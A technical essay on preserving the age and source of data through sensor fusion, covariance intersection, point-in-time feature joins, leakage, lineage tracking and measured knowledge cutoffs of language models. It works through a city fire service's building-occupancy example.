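The first version missed nearly all pedestrians when the image and the laser points were taken a tenth of a second apart. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, more than the width of a person, so the two no longer line up.

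The failing version received the time differences as input, but they apparently did not help, because its training data contained hardly any stale images and it could not learn what an unusual difference meant. Passing dates to a model is therefore not enough if all its training examples were fresh.

It is less clear whether the second version, which was trained on mistimed data, learned to correct for the delay or only to rely less on the camera. The ordinary version found pedestrians slightly better with the camera switched off than with a perfectly timed camera. The data also comes from one company's cars and is not public.

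Fan and colleagues recommend using a sensor's data until it reaches an age limit, such as 150 milliseconds, and ignoring it after that. This works for the camera, but the network did much worse without its laser scanners. Performance also fell on both synchronised and stale inputs when the ratio of mistimed to ordinary training data reached about 20%.

### One source that looks like two

If the service combines the inspection with the copy of it in the housing department's register, it counts one visit twice. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this double counting "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

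The date rule is immune to this, since the newer of two identical dates is still the same date. The estimate is not. How much damage the copy does depends on how the service treats it:

| Treatment of the copy | People on 1 October | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a copy and left out | 20.1 | 72.2 |
| A second inspection on 15 January 2024 | 20.2 | 72.0 |
| An independent estimate by the housing department, carried forward to 1 September 2026 | 25.2 | 55.5 |
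| An inspection on 1 June 2026, when the department updated its register | 34.5 | 24.2 |

If the copy carries the correct date, it does almost no harm. It makes the original count look more precise, but 960 days of drift matter far more than its precision. If the copy carries the register's date instead, it looks like a recent inspection that confirms the old one, and it far outweighs the meter.

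The third row shows a subtler mistake. The inspection and the department's estimate each have a variance of 196 on 1 September, and a program that treats them as independent calculates a combined variance of 98. But both leave out the same people moving in and out, so their errors are related. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) lists three causes of related errors: shared drift like this, a shared starting estimate and shared measurements.

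The program can use lineage to detect the copy. Before combining two figures, it traces each to its original observations. If both come from the visit of 15 January 2024, it uses that visit once. This requires lineage for individual records, which "Building features without losing their dates" covers. The check fails if a clerk retypes the number without noting where it came from.

Sensor networks need more detailed records because their nodes pass on estimates that already mix several measurements. In Radtke and colleagues' method, each node records the errors from every other node separately. When two nodes exchange estimates, they can use these records to identify the errors they share. The record of shared drift grows with every time step, so the nodes keep only recent entries in full and replace the rest with a conservative upper limit.

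### Covariance intersection and its cost

Often nobody can work out what information two estimates share. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, give the example of cars, pedestrians' phones and roadside stations that exchange estimates, so that it soon becomes impossible to tell which sensor supplied what. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a robot can have the same problem when it reuses an old map.

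Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection* for such cases in 1997. It resembles the ordinary rule of adding precisions, but the two weights have to add up to one:

1 / new variance = ω / P₁ + (1 − ω) / P₂

The program chooses the ω between 0 and 1 that minimizes the new variance, and weights the two estimates accordingly. Graf gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The ordinary rule gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is too low if the second estimate is a copy of the first. Covariance intersection gives 1, so adding a copy doesn't make the result look more certain than it is.

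When the estimates are single numbers, the method selects the one with the smaller variance and discards the other, as Forsling and colleagues point out. On 1 September the inspection has a variance of 196 and the meter 100, so the city would keep the meter's estimate, with its standard deviation of 10 people, and ignore the inspection. On 1 October the variance would be 106, compared with 72.2 if the city combined the two as independent sources. If they really are independent, the city has discarded useful evidence.

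Covariance intersection does better when each source is precise where the other is imprecise. Suppose one survey locates a building with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another survey has the reverse. Combining them with this method gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. That is twice the 0.9 that independent surveys would justify, but the total variance of 3.6 is much lower than the 10 of either survey alone.

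A better formula cannot remove this drawback. In *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) proved that covariance intersection is the best possible rule among weighted combinations that have no systematic error and never understate the variance, whatever the two sources share. This holds even when each source covers only part of what the user wants to know.

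To do better, one has to know something about the shared errors. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) uses the known part of these errors, such as drift that affects every estimate. *Inverse covariance intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, gives tighter results when the overlap comes from information common to both estimates. The city would probably lose less by recording that the register copied the inspection than by not knowing it.

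Covariance intersection also needs a correct variance for each source, which depends on the source's date. If the service dates the register's figure to an inspection on 1 June 2026, it gives that figure a variance of 22.4 on 1 September. This is the smallest of the three variances, so the method selects the register's copy and discards both the real inspection and the meter. The crew would then see an estimate of 40 people with a variance of 28.4, based on a visit 990 days earlier.

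## Building features without losing their dates

The city's model needs a table with one row per case and one value in each column, so a program has to turn the city's records into features such as average consumption or number of residents. Most of the usual methods for computing a feature produce a number that looks current even when the underlying records are old.

### How common features hide their age

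A window average mixes old and new readings. Suppose a household used 300 kWh of electricity a month until it moved out at the end of June 2026. On 1 September its average over the past twelve months is still 250 kWh, because the household lived there for ten of those months.

Programs that build monthly tables often carry the last value forward until a new one arrives. The inspector's count of 40 people then appears in all 33 months from January 2024 to September 2026, although it comes from one visit. Other programs fill a gap with the column's average, which nobody observed for that building. An average that includes later records can also give the model information from the future, a risk that *bioLeak* (2026) describes for any preprocessing step.

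An encoding turns a category into a number. For example, an engineer may replace a district's name with the share of past calls there in which crews found residents. That share goes out of date as the district changes, but it looks like a fixed property of the place.

Finally, many services compute features in advance and keep the results in a cache, a store for quick access. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives a limit for the age of such a value:

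age ≤ delay of the source + time between recomputations + delay in reading

One of Rajula's example features is recomputed every 10 seconds from a source with a 15-second delay. Its value is always between 15 and 25 seconds old, ignoring the small reading delay. A decision that needs data from the last 12 seconds can never use it, however often the program reads the cache.

The limit holds only if the program recomputes the feature on schedule. An early version of Rajula's test system recomputed a feature only when a new message arrived, so when a source stopped sending messages, the age of its feature grew without limit. In the city's case, a meter that stopped reporting could leave a building marked "occupied" indefinitely.

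| Feature | Dates to keep beside the value |
|---|---|
| Window average | Start and end of the window, and the observation time of the latest reading in it |
| Value carried forward | The original observation time, not the month of the row |
| Filled-in gap | No observation time, but a flag and the date range of the records behind the substitute |
| Encoding | When the program computed the code, and the latest outcome it used |
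| Cached value | Observation times of the inputs, and separately the time of computation |

### The point-in-time join

Suppose a fire crew went to the building on 1 March 2022, when it was still a warehouse, and the city wants to use that call as a training example. The row should contain only what the service could have known on that day. It should therefore leave out the aerial image from June 2021, because the city didn't load it until 4 March 2023.

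A *point-in-time join* gives each training example only the data available at that example's date. For each case, the program takes these steps:

1. Find all records about the same building.
2. Discard those that someone observed on or after the case date.
3. Discard those that the city loaded on or after the case date.
4. Of the remaining records, take the one with the latest observation time. If it has several versions, take the one loaded last.
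5. Copy the value and its observation time into the training row, or leave both blank if no record remains.

In PostgreSQL, the join looks like this:

```sql
SELECT c.case_id, c.case_date, o.use_type, o.observed_on,
       c.case_date - o.observed_on AS age_days
FROM training_cases c
LEFT JOIN LATERAL (
  SELECT use_type, observed_on
  FROM observations
  WHERE building_id = c.building_id
    AND observed_on < c.case_date
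    AND loaded_on   < c.case_date
  ORDER BY observed_on DESC, loaded_on DESC
  LIMIT 1
) o ON TRUE;
```

The comparisons are strict because these columns hold only days, and a report with the same date as the call may describe what the crew found there. With the image and the inspection as the only records, three case dates give these results:

| Case date | Observed by then | Observed and loaded by then |
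|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Warehouse, 264 days old | No record |
| 1 June 2023 | Warehouse, 721 days old | Warehouse, 721 days old |
| 17 January 2024 | Dwelling, 2 days old | Warehouse, 951 days old |

By 17 January 2024 the inspector had visited but the city had not yet loaded the report, so the live service still had only the old image. Using the middle column would train a model as if inspection results arrived two days after a visit, when they actually take five.

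If every date is correct, the load condition is enough, because any record that the city loaded before the case was also observed before it. The observation condition catches wrong dates, such as a 2024 report that a clerk dated 2025. It is also the only condition the join can check if the city has lost its load times, for instance when moving to a new database. The join can then allow for each source's expected delay, as *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) recommends. If aerial images usually take 21 months to arrive, a case from March 2022 may use only images taken before June 2020. This is less precise than using recorded load times, because some images arrive sooner and others later.

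A feature built from past outcomes must also include only those reported by the feature's date. If a crew answered a call on 25 February 2022 but filed its report on 5 March, that call must not count towards the district's share of occupied buildings on 1 March.

### What feature stores do by default

A *feature store* is a database that supplies features for both training and live use. It usually has an offline part, which keeps every version of a value, and an online part, which keeps only the latest for quick lookups. Feature stores can run the join automatically. The store described in Microsoft's *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join* matches each case with the most recent earlier value.

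Feast, a widely used open-source feature store, checks only one of the two conditions unless the user asks for both. According to Feast's *Point-in-time joins*, the default join compares the case date with a record's event time, which corresponds to the observation time here. It uses the creation time only to choose between records with the same event time, picking the one created last. The training data can therefore include a correction made after the case date, or the aerial image in the March 2022 example.

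The option `filter_by_created_timestamp=True` adds the load condition and excludes records without a creation time. Storage systems that do not support the option raise an error, which is much better than ignoring it. The option works as intended only if the creation time is when the value became available to the live service. As in the satellite catalogues, a field called "created" can mean several other things.

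Feature stores also have an expiry setting, or time to live, which limits how far back the join can search. Feast counts back from the date of each training case, not from today. With a limit of 730 days, the city's image is usable for a case on 1 June 2023, but a case on 1 July gets a blank because the image is then 751 days old.

The blank left by an expired value looks the same as the blank for a building nobody has ever observed. The difference matters to a fire crew, because a two-year-old picture of a warehouse still provides some evidence, though weak. It is safer to keep the observation time in the row even after the value expires. The live service must also apply the age limit used for the training data, or the model will receive older values than it was trained on.

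### Why training and live use come to differ

Engineers call such differences *training-serving skew*. A common cause is that one team writes a feature for historical data and another team rewrites it for the live service. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, defines each of its 29 features once. Software translates each definition into three programs, one each for historical data, streams and live lookups, and tests check that the three agree. The definition also fixes details that two programmers could easily handle differently. For example, a time window includes its first moment but excludes the transaction the model is scoring and any other in the same millisecond.

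Shared code does not help when records arrive late. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *USDB*, describe this problem at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They frequently see models improve in tests on historical data and then do worse with real users, and name inconsistent user histories as a primary cause. In their example, a user performs actions 2 to 8, but actions 4 and 5 are delayed, so the live model receives only 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. If the training program later selects everything between times 2 and 8, it also gets 4 and 5.

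ByteDance's solution is to number every action in order of arrival and save the highest number the live model had received. The training program then leaves out anything with a higher number. This also works for values that change. If a user had watched 2 minutes of a video when the model made its prediction and the total later rose to 5, the training example should contain 2, so the system must keep the earlier value or the records needed to recompute it.

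Meta used to copy a user's whole history into every training example. This is safe, but in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate that with very long histories, storing and preparing the data took more resources than the training itself. The new system copies only the recent part of the history. For the older part, it saves the start and end times and the length, and retrieves it again during training.

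Meta's method assumes that the older part of a history no longer changes. That is probably reasonable for clicks, which mostly arrive within a day, but the city's aerial image arrived after 632 days. If the city saved only start and end times, it would later retrieve the image for cases that were handled without it. The city has far fewer cases than Meta, so it can save the exact inputs and their dates with every answer the service gives. Cases from before it starts doing this will still need the join.

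### How much leakage inflates results

*Leakage* is the use of information that would not have been available at the time of a prediction. It makes a model look better in tests than it is in use.

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage in all four datasets of a well-known benchmark. The models predict, for instance, how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. On three of the datasets, each correct answer describes a single day about five days after its date stamp, but the test program gave it to the models as an input right after that stamp. Methods that reuse past answers could therefore use data from about five days in the future.

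The researchers corrected this by withholding each answer until the day it describes had ended. The methods that reuse past answers then lost between 3% and 17% of their score, while those that use only the interactions were essentially unaffected. On one dataset, a version of the leading method fell from first place to seventh.

The fourth dataset covers yearly trade between countries. All trades in a year have the same date stamp, and the test program gave the models those trades before asking them to predict how that year's trade was distributed. A counter that learns nothing scored a perfect 1.000, which fell to 0.855 after the correction. The data files and the program that generates the answers have not changed since 2023, so every published result based on the official files and test program is affected.

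Some leakage barely affects scores. On the first three datasets, some interactions also reached the models up to a few hours early, but removing them changed the scores of simple counting methods by at most 0.0002. The models had to predict about five days ahead, so a few extra hours of data hardly helped.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared how kinds of leakage affect AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, across 2,047 datasets. Scaling values or filling gaps using averages from the whole dataset raised AUC by less than 0.005. Splitting cases into training and test sets at random, without regard to time, raised it by 0.023 on average in datasets with genuine dates. Only 14 datasets had such dates, and the effect was close to zero where the data did not change over time. The experiment tested how researchers split cases,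 not how they join features, but it suggests that an engineer with limited time should check the order of events before checking how averages were computed.

Scores can be inflated more when language models "forecast" events from before their knowledge cutoff. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a system that filtered out later information scored 0.017 lower than an unfiltered one on legal cases, 0.111 lower on stocks and 0.194 lower on basketball salaries.

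Leakage of all kinds is common in research. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had found 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

### Age as an input to the model

Once the date is in the training row, the engineer can also give it to the model. *Probabilistic Imputation for Time-series Classification with Missing Data* (2023) describes a common method that supplies three numbers for each measurement: the value (or an average if it is missing), a flag for whether it was measured, and the time since the last measurement. A model can then learn to rely less on an old head count than on a new one.

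GRU-D, which Che and colleagues introduced in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) and published in a journal in 2018, builds this into the network. When a value is missing, GRU-D lets the last one fade towards the average. *Probabilistic Learning of Multivariate Time Series with Temporal Irregularity* (2023) gives the formulas:

estimate = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

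γ = exp(−max(0, w × time since last value + b))

The network learns *w* and *b* from the data, so each kind of measurement can decay at its own rate. GRU-D also applies a similar decay to its hidden state, the numbers that summarize its inputs so far.

Suppose the average building of this type has 12 residents, *w* is 0.002 per day and *b* is zero. Thirty days after the inspector counted 40 people, the estimate is 38.4. After 990 days it is 15.9, and 86% of the weight is on the average. GRU-D does not give a variance with its estimate, as the Kalman filter does, so a user cannot tell that 15.9 mostly reflects other buildings. If the city shows this estimate to anyone, it should include γ and the inspection date.

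GRU-D was still a common baseline for new methods in 2023. Whether fading works well depends on what the value fades towards. Rajula compared ways to replace counts of recent events when those counts were too old to use. Fading them towards zero did slightly worse than carrying the last value forward, because it missed real cases. This does not directly test GRU-D, which fades values towards an average. But a city that let head counts fade to zero would make the same mistake, with worse consequences.

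As with the driverless-car network described earlier, a model can use a value's age only if its training data also contains old values. A correct point-in-time join helps because it gives each past case the records the live service had at the time, including the old ones.

A model can also learn things from the age of its data that the engineer did not intend. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 174 of the tests, they compared how well the timing and the result predicted survival, and timing did better for 118. Hospital routine is probably the reason. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff take routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A test at another hour often means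 a doctor is worried.

The same could happen in the city if inspectors mostly visit warehouses after neighbours complain about people living there. A recent inspection would then predict that a warehouse has residents, whatever the inspector found. The prediction might be accurate for years and then fail when the city starts to inspect buildings in rotation. Flags for missing values have the same weakness, because they also depend on somebody's decision about what to measure.

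Discarding a useful signal for this reason alone would be wasteful, but the city should know how much the model depends on it. One test is to train a second model on only the dates and flags. If the second model does nearly as well as the full model, the full model may have learned more about the inspectors' habits than about the state of the buildings. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes control analyses that measure how much such patterns contribute to its predictions. If the model depends on the signal too much, the city can leave the dates out of the model's inputs and still keep them beside the values for people to read.

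### Recording which rows each row came from

The join above keeps the observation time of one value. A real pipeline then filters, merges and recodes the table many times, and an engineer may forget to copy the date at any step. Record-level lineage is a safeguard because it lets anyone trace a row back to the original record and look up its date.

Chapman, Missier and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science*, record the lineage of every cell. For each type of operation, such as removing a column or filling in a missing value, they wrote a template in the PROV standard. Each time the operation changes a cell, their software fills in the template and saves the result in a database. They also tried the usual method, in which a programmer adds a few general notes to the code. With those notes they could answer only 4 of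 their 12 kinds of question, and could not answer "which inputs influenced this value?" With the detailed records they could answer all 12.

Recording this much detail takes a lot of time and storage. One of their test pipelines prepares 32,561 census records and normally takes about 8 seconds. Recording the lineage of a single step, which turned seven columns of categories into many columns of zeros and ones, added 386 seconds. The lineage of the whole pipeline took up 3.8 GB.

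*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* describes a design that uses far fewer computing resources. For each step, the software stores only which input rows produced each output row, plus a short code for the columns. The code 10011, for instance, means that a step kept the first, fourth and fifth of five columns. Tracking rows through a filter takes little extra work because they keep their original numbers. Before a join, the software adds an identifier to every row, then reads the identifiers from the joined rows.

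| | Cell by cell (Chapman and colleagues) | Row by row, plus column codes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, credit data (1,000 records) | 187 MB | 0.36 MB |
| Memory, criminal justice data (7,214 records) | 219 MB | 3.5 MB |
| Memory, census data (32,561 records) | 4,012 MB | 10.4 MB |

Recording took less than two seconds in each of these pipelines, and answering questions about the census data took milliseconds. In a separate test that joined tables of up to 2.6 million rows, tracing a row took about 0.04 seconds on average, regardless of table size. The older method could not process the two largest joins.

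The design with smaller records doesn't link filled-in values to their sources. If a program replaces a missing head count with the column's average, the stored link leads back to the same building's row, where the count was blank, and not to the other rows, which supplied the average. The software can recompute the average because it keeps a copy of the table from before such steps, but someone who follows only the link will find no date. Chapman and colleagues link the new value to every value in the column, which is correct but is one reason their records are large.

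The lower-overhead method also keeps its records in working memory, since it is meant for engineers still developing a pipeline. A city that may have to explain a decision years later would need to save the records to disk.

Lineage can also reveal leakage. After the training table is built, a program can trace every row to its sources and compare their load times with the case date. If the row for 1 March 2022 leads back to a picture loaded in March 2023, the join is wrong.

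### How often to refresh a feature

It seems obvious that more frequent updates keep features fresher, but this is true only up to a point. Network researchers define the *age of information* as the time since the source generated the newest update that has arrived. In 2012 Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser worked out its average for a simple queue, in which updates arrive at random and one processor handles them in order of arrival. If the processor can handle μ updates a minute and λ arrive, then ρ = λ/μ is the share of its capacity in use, and:

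average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ² / (1 − ρ))

The term 1/ρ is large when updates are rare. The last term grows without limit as the processor approaches full capacity, because each update waits behind older ones. For a processor that takes one minute per update on average, the results are:

| Capacity in use | Average age |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 minutes |
| 25% | 5.1 minutes |
| 53% | 3.5 minutes |
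| 90% | 10.2 minutes |
| 95% | 20.1 minutes |

The update rate that keeps the data freshest uses about 53% of the processor's capacity. Sending more updates because the processor is idle almost half the time would make the data older.

Rajula found a similar effect in a simulated feature store that could recompute twenty features a second. When demand exceeded that capacity, the share of wrong decisions rose from 0.4% to 92% under a policy that replaced any value over its age limit with the last acceptable one. Waiting for fresh values led to far fewer errors but slower answers.

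The 53% applies only to this kind of queue. If a new update can replace older ones that are still waiting or in process, the average age in the same model keeps falling as updates become more frequent. Replacing updates works when the live service needs only a meter's latest reading, but not for a twelve-month average or the archive from which the city builds its training cases, which both need every reading.

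## What training keeps of dates and sources

Every value in the city's training table now has an observation time. Training turns that table into weights, and the dates do not survive.

A model with a single weight is enough to show why. Suppose the weight estimates how often a warehouse with low electricity consumption has people living in it. It starts at 0.5, and each past case moves it a tenth of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for occupied and 0 for empty:

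new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (outcome − old weight)

Crews found such warehouses empty in 2009 and 2016 and occupied in 2025. Training on these three cases in order moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.45, then 0.405, then 0.4645. Nobody can tell from 0.4645 which years went into it. The same three cases in reverse order would have produced 0.4455.

An engineer with a log of the cases can still work out each one's share of the final weight. The 2025 case accounts for 10%, the 2016 case for 9% and the 2009 case for 8.1%, and the rest comes from the starting value. In a neural network, the shares do not separate this way because how far an example moves one weight depends on all the other weights at that moment, and therefore on every earlier example.

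*ProvQML* (2026), a system that records complete lineage while it trains regression models, links each of the model's parameters to every entry in the training table at every step. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, this took 273 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for training alone. The date rule for combined results assigns the oldest date among the records used jointly, so every weight in the city's model would get the date of the oldest training case, which would be correct but useless to a fire crew.

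Engineers can still record what went into a training run, test how recent a model's knowledge is, and estimate which examples influenced a particular output.

### Recording what went into a run

Run-tracking software logs the inputs, settings and results of each training run. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, describe a library that writes this log in the PROV format. It records files such as the source code and saved versions of the model, values that the engineer sets once, such as the size of each training step, and values that change during the run, such as the prediction error and power consumption. The city needs only a few extra lines in its training program:

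```python
yprov4ml.start_run(
    prov_user_namespace="https://city.example",
    experiment_name="occupancy",
    provenance_save_dir="prov"
)
yprov4ml.log_dataset(train_data, "train_data")
yprov4ml.log_param("observed_oldest", str(observed_on.min()))
yprov4ml.log_param("observed_median", str(observed_on.median()))
yprov4ml.log_param("observed_newest", str(observed_on.max()))
# training happens here
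yprov4ml.end_run(create_graph=True)
```

Here `observed_on` holds the observation times from the point-in-time join. The city has to add those three lines itself and can easily forget them. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, list the provenance that engineers should save, including the dates when the data was collected and labelled. But when they tried yProv4ML on a simple linear regression, they required only the training data, the test data, the cleaning steps and the resulting formula. The values they print from the log include the run's start date, 15 October 2025, and its duration, 38 seconds, but nothing that shows how old the data was. The log worked well for its intended purpose, since they could use it to rebuild the same formula in Excel.

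Run tracking takes very little time or storage. ProvLake, an older tool, made two log entries for every batch of training examples, or about 15,000 per run. In the configuration that *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019) highlights, this added 8.6 seconds to a run of 21.3 minutes, or 0.67%. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) doesn't report how much time yProv4ML adds, but it does report that moving the long series of measurements into a format designed for numbers shrank a log from 39.8 MB to 2.7 MB.

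These tools have much lower overhead than ProvQML because they record which dataset a run used but do not track individual rows. Padovani and colleagues mention tracking each sample's contribution only as possible future work. The log is also useless without the version of the table it refers to, so the city has to exempt that version from automatic clean-up.

### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

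Most developers of large language models publish neither their logs nor their data. Apart from the summaries that European and Californian law require, users typically get one date, the knowledge cutoff.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether one date can describe everything a model has learned. They define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. For Wikipedia, they measured it as follows:

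1. They collected 5,000 frequently edited pages, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They calculated how well the model predicts the start of each version, token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. For each month, they discarded the most extreme 2.5% of results at either end and averaged the rest.
4. The month with the best average is the effective cutoff.

Their measure of prediction is *perplexity*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

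perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

For some models, the result matched the documentation. Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, which contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

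Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this in the training data. First, developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web. A new crawl contains many old pages, including out-of-date copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Second, the programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ in small ways, such as spacing or reference numbers. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions before 2023, and the old versions often appeared several times.

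A model's effective cutoff seems to depend more on the number of copies than on the date of the newest one. The Pile's creators deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without the duplicates, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. FalconRW was trained on data that excluded Wikipedia's own site, but it still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because of copies on other sites.

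If a model has a stated cutoff of 2023, its knowledge of a subject may therefore still date from 2019, even if the developer included a 2023 source on that subject. If a city's fire rules changed in 2022 and dozens of websites still quote the old rules, a model may well repeat them.

### What tests of newer models have found

The perplexity method requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. In newer tests, researchers ask the model about dated events and look for the month when its answers get worse.

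*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but does not indicate the first, almost two years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on a large body of text that ended in early 2023 and then added a smaller selection.

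In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked models 20 times what the market did after a given month. A model's measured cutoff is the last month for which it recalls an outcome in more than 10% of attempts. Twelve of the 15 models recalled outcomes better than chance, and their measured cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the twelve also had an official cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of them, the same for one and a month later for one.

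Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a curve that falls from a high level to a low one, and report the first month at the low level. For comparison with the other tests, the table below gives the month before that, which is the last month with better knowledge.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Subject of the test |
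|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | June or July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Prices and economic figures |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Market movements |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | January 2025 | Financial facts |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Market movements |
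| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | May 2026 | Financial facts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | May 2026 | Financial facts |

Llama 3.3 has two measured cutoffs more than two years apart, and both may be right. A major news event appears in thousands of articles, while a stock price at the end of a particular month appears in few, so the model forgets the price or never learns it. Cutoffs also differ by subject within one test. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues found a cutoff of March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic policy.

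Even the stated cutoff dates are not always clear. For gpt-oss-120b, Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024, while *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, gives June. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole. More developers should publish both, since the training data can extend past the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable.

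A model's measured knowledge cutoff can be earlier than the stated one even when the developer's date is accurate. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data always covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. Developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024, so it may have learned something about those events that the test could not detect.

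The opposite error, knowledge that goes beyond the stated date, is well established for GPT-6 Astra, but the gap is only one month. The table shows a gap of three months for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, because when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on random samples of their questions, the last month before accuracy dropped fell anywhere between February and May 2026. Some of the drops they detect are also small. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 37% correct to 27%, and guessing gives 25%.

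Someone who wants current advice should assume that a model's knowledge ends well before the stated cutoff, while someone testing its forecasts on past events should assume that it ends later than stated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be a few months after the stated one, because developers do not publish the date with such tests in mind. If a model's weights do not change after release, the release date is a safe upper limit for the real cutoff.

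A service can also supply facts newer than those in its model's weights, for example by retrieving documents or adding a note to the conversation. According to the same paper, Anthropic's Claude app, which had a stated cutoff of November 2024, reportedly began each conversation with a note that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025.

### Asking the model, or giving it a date

A model can give the wrong date for its own training cutoff. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok 4 gave November 2023, about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the measured date.

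Models are not much better at reporting which individual facts they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, collected 2,226 dated American stock prices, economic figures and interest-rate decisions. They asked models to choose the right value, and separately to choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that were hard to guess, but claimed to know only 38% of all facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

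Telling the models to answer as if it were an earlier date, a common practice in forecasting tests, reduced the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, the model chose Intel's share price a month later, correct to the cent, from four options.

If the city wanted to test whether a language model could have predicted the fires of 2024, the instruction "today is 1 January 2024" would not make the test valid. Some of the answers presented as predictions would be recalled from training data written after that date.

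van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a sense of time that is even harder to change. They gave models the words "In 2022 there", with many different years, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year in which the past tense is less likely serves as the model's current year. In 13 models that had not yet gone through later training to follow instructions, it differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, instruction-trained models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but the tense of their verbs matched it in only 1.7%.

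On the same 13 models, the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years. The comparison is not quite fair, because verb tenses indicate roughly where the training data ends, whereas Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of Wikipedia a model had absorbed. A four-year gap between that version and the end of the training data counts as an error in this comparison, but it is the kind of result they were looking for.

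### Building dates and sources into training

Several groups have tried to keep dates or sources by changing the training itself.

The simplest method is to write the date in front of each text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), by Dhingra and colleagues, tested this on facts that change, with a separate question for each year in which a fact was true. Models trained with dates memorised such facts better than models trained on more text without dates, and took less computation to update with new data. A six-token date lengthens a 600-token article by only 1%. Finding the right date takes more work, because using the date of the web crawl would teach the model that old facts are new.

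Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave every document an identifier and trained a model to associate it with the document's content. A second round of training taught the model to cite the identifier when asked for a source. This would suit the city, because a program could look up the cited document's observation time in a table. The citations were faithful, and the model's general ability to predict text barely declined. But the experiments used synthetic data, and good citations depended on adding altered copies of the documents. Nobody seems to have shown that this works for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

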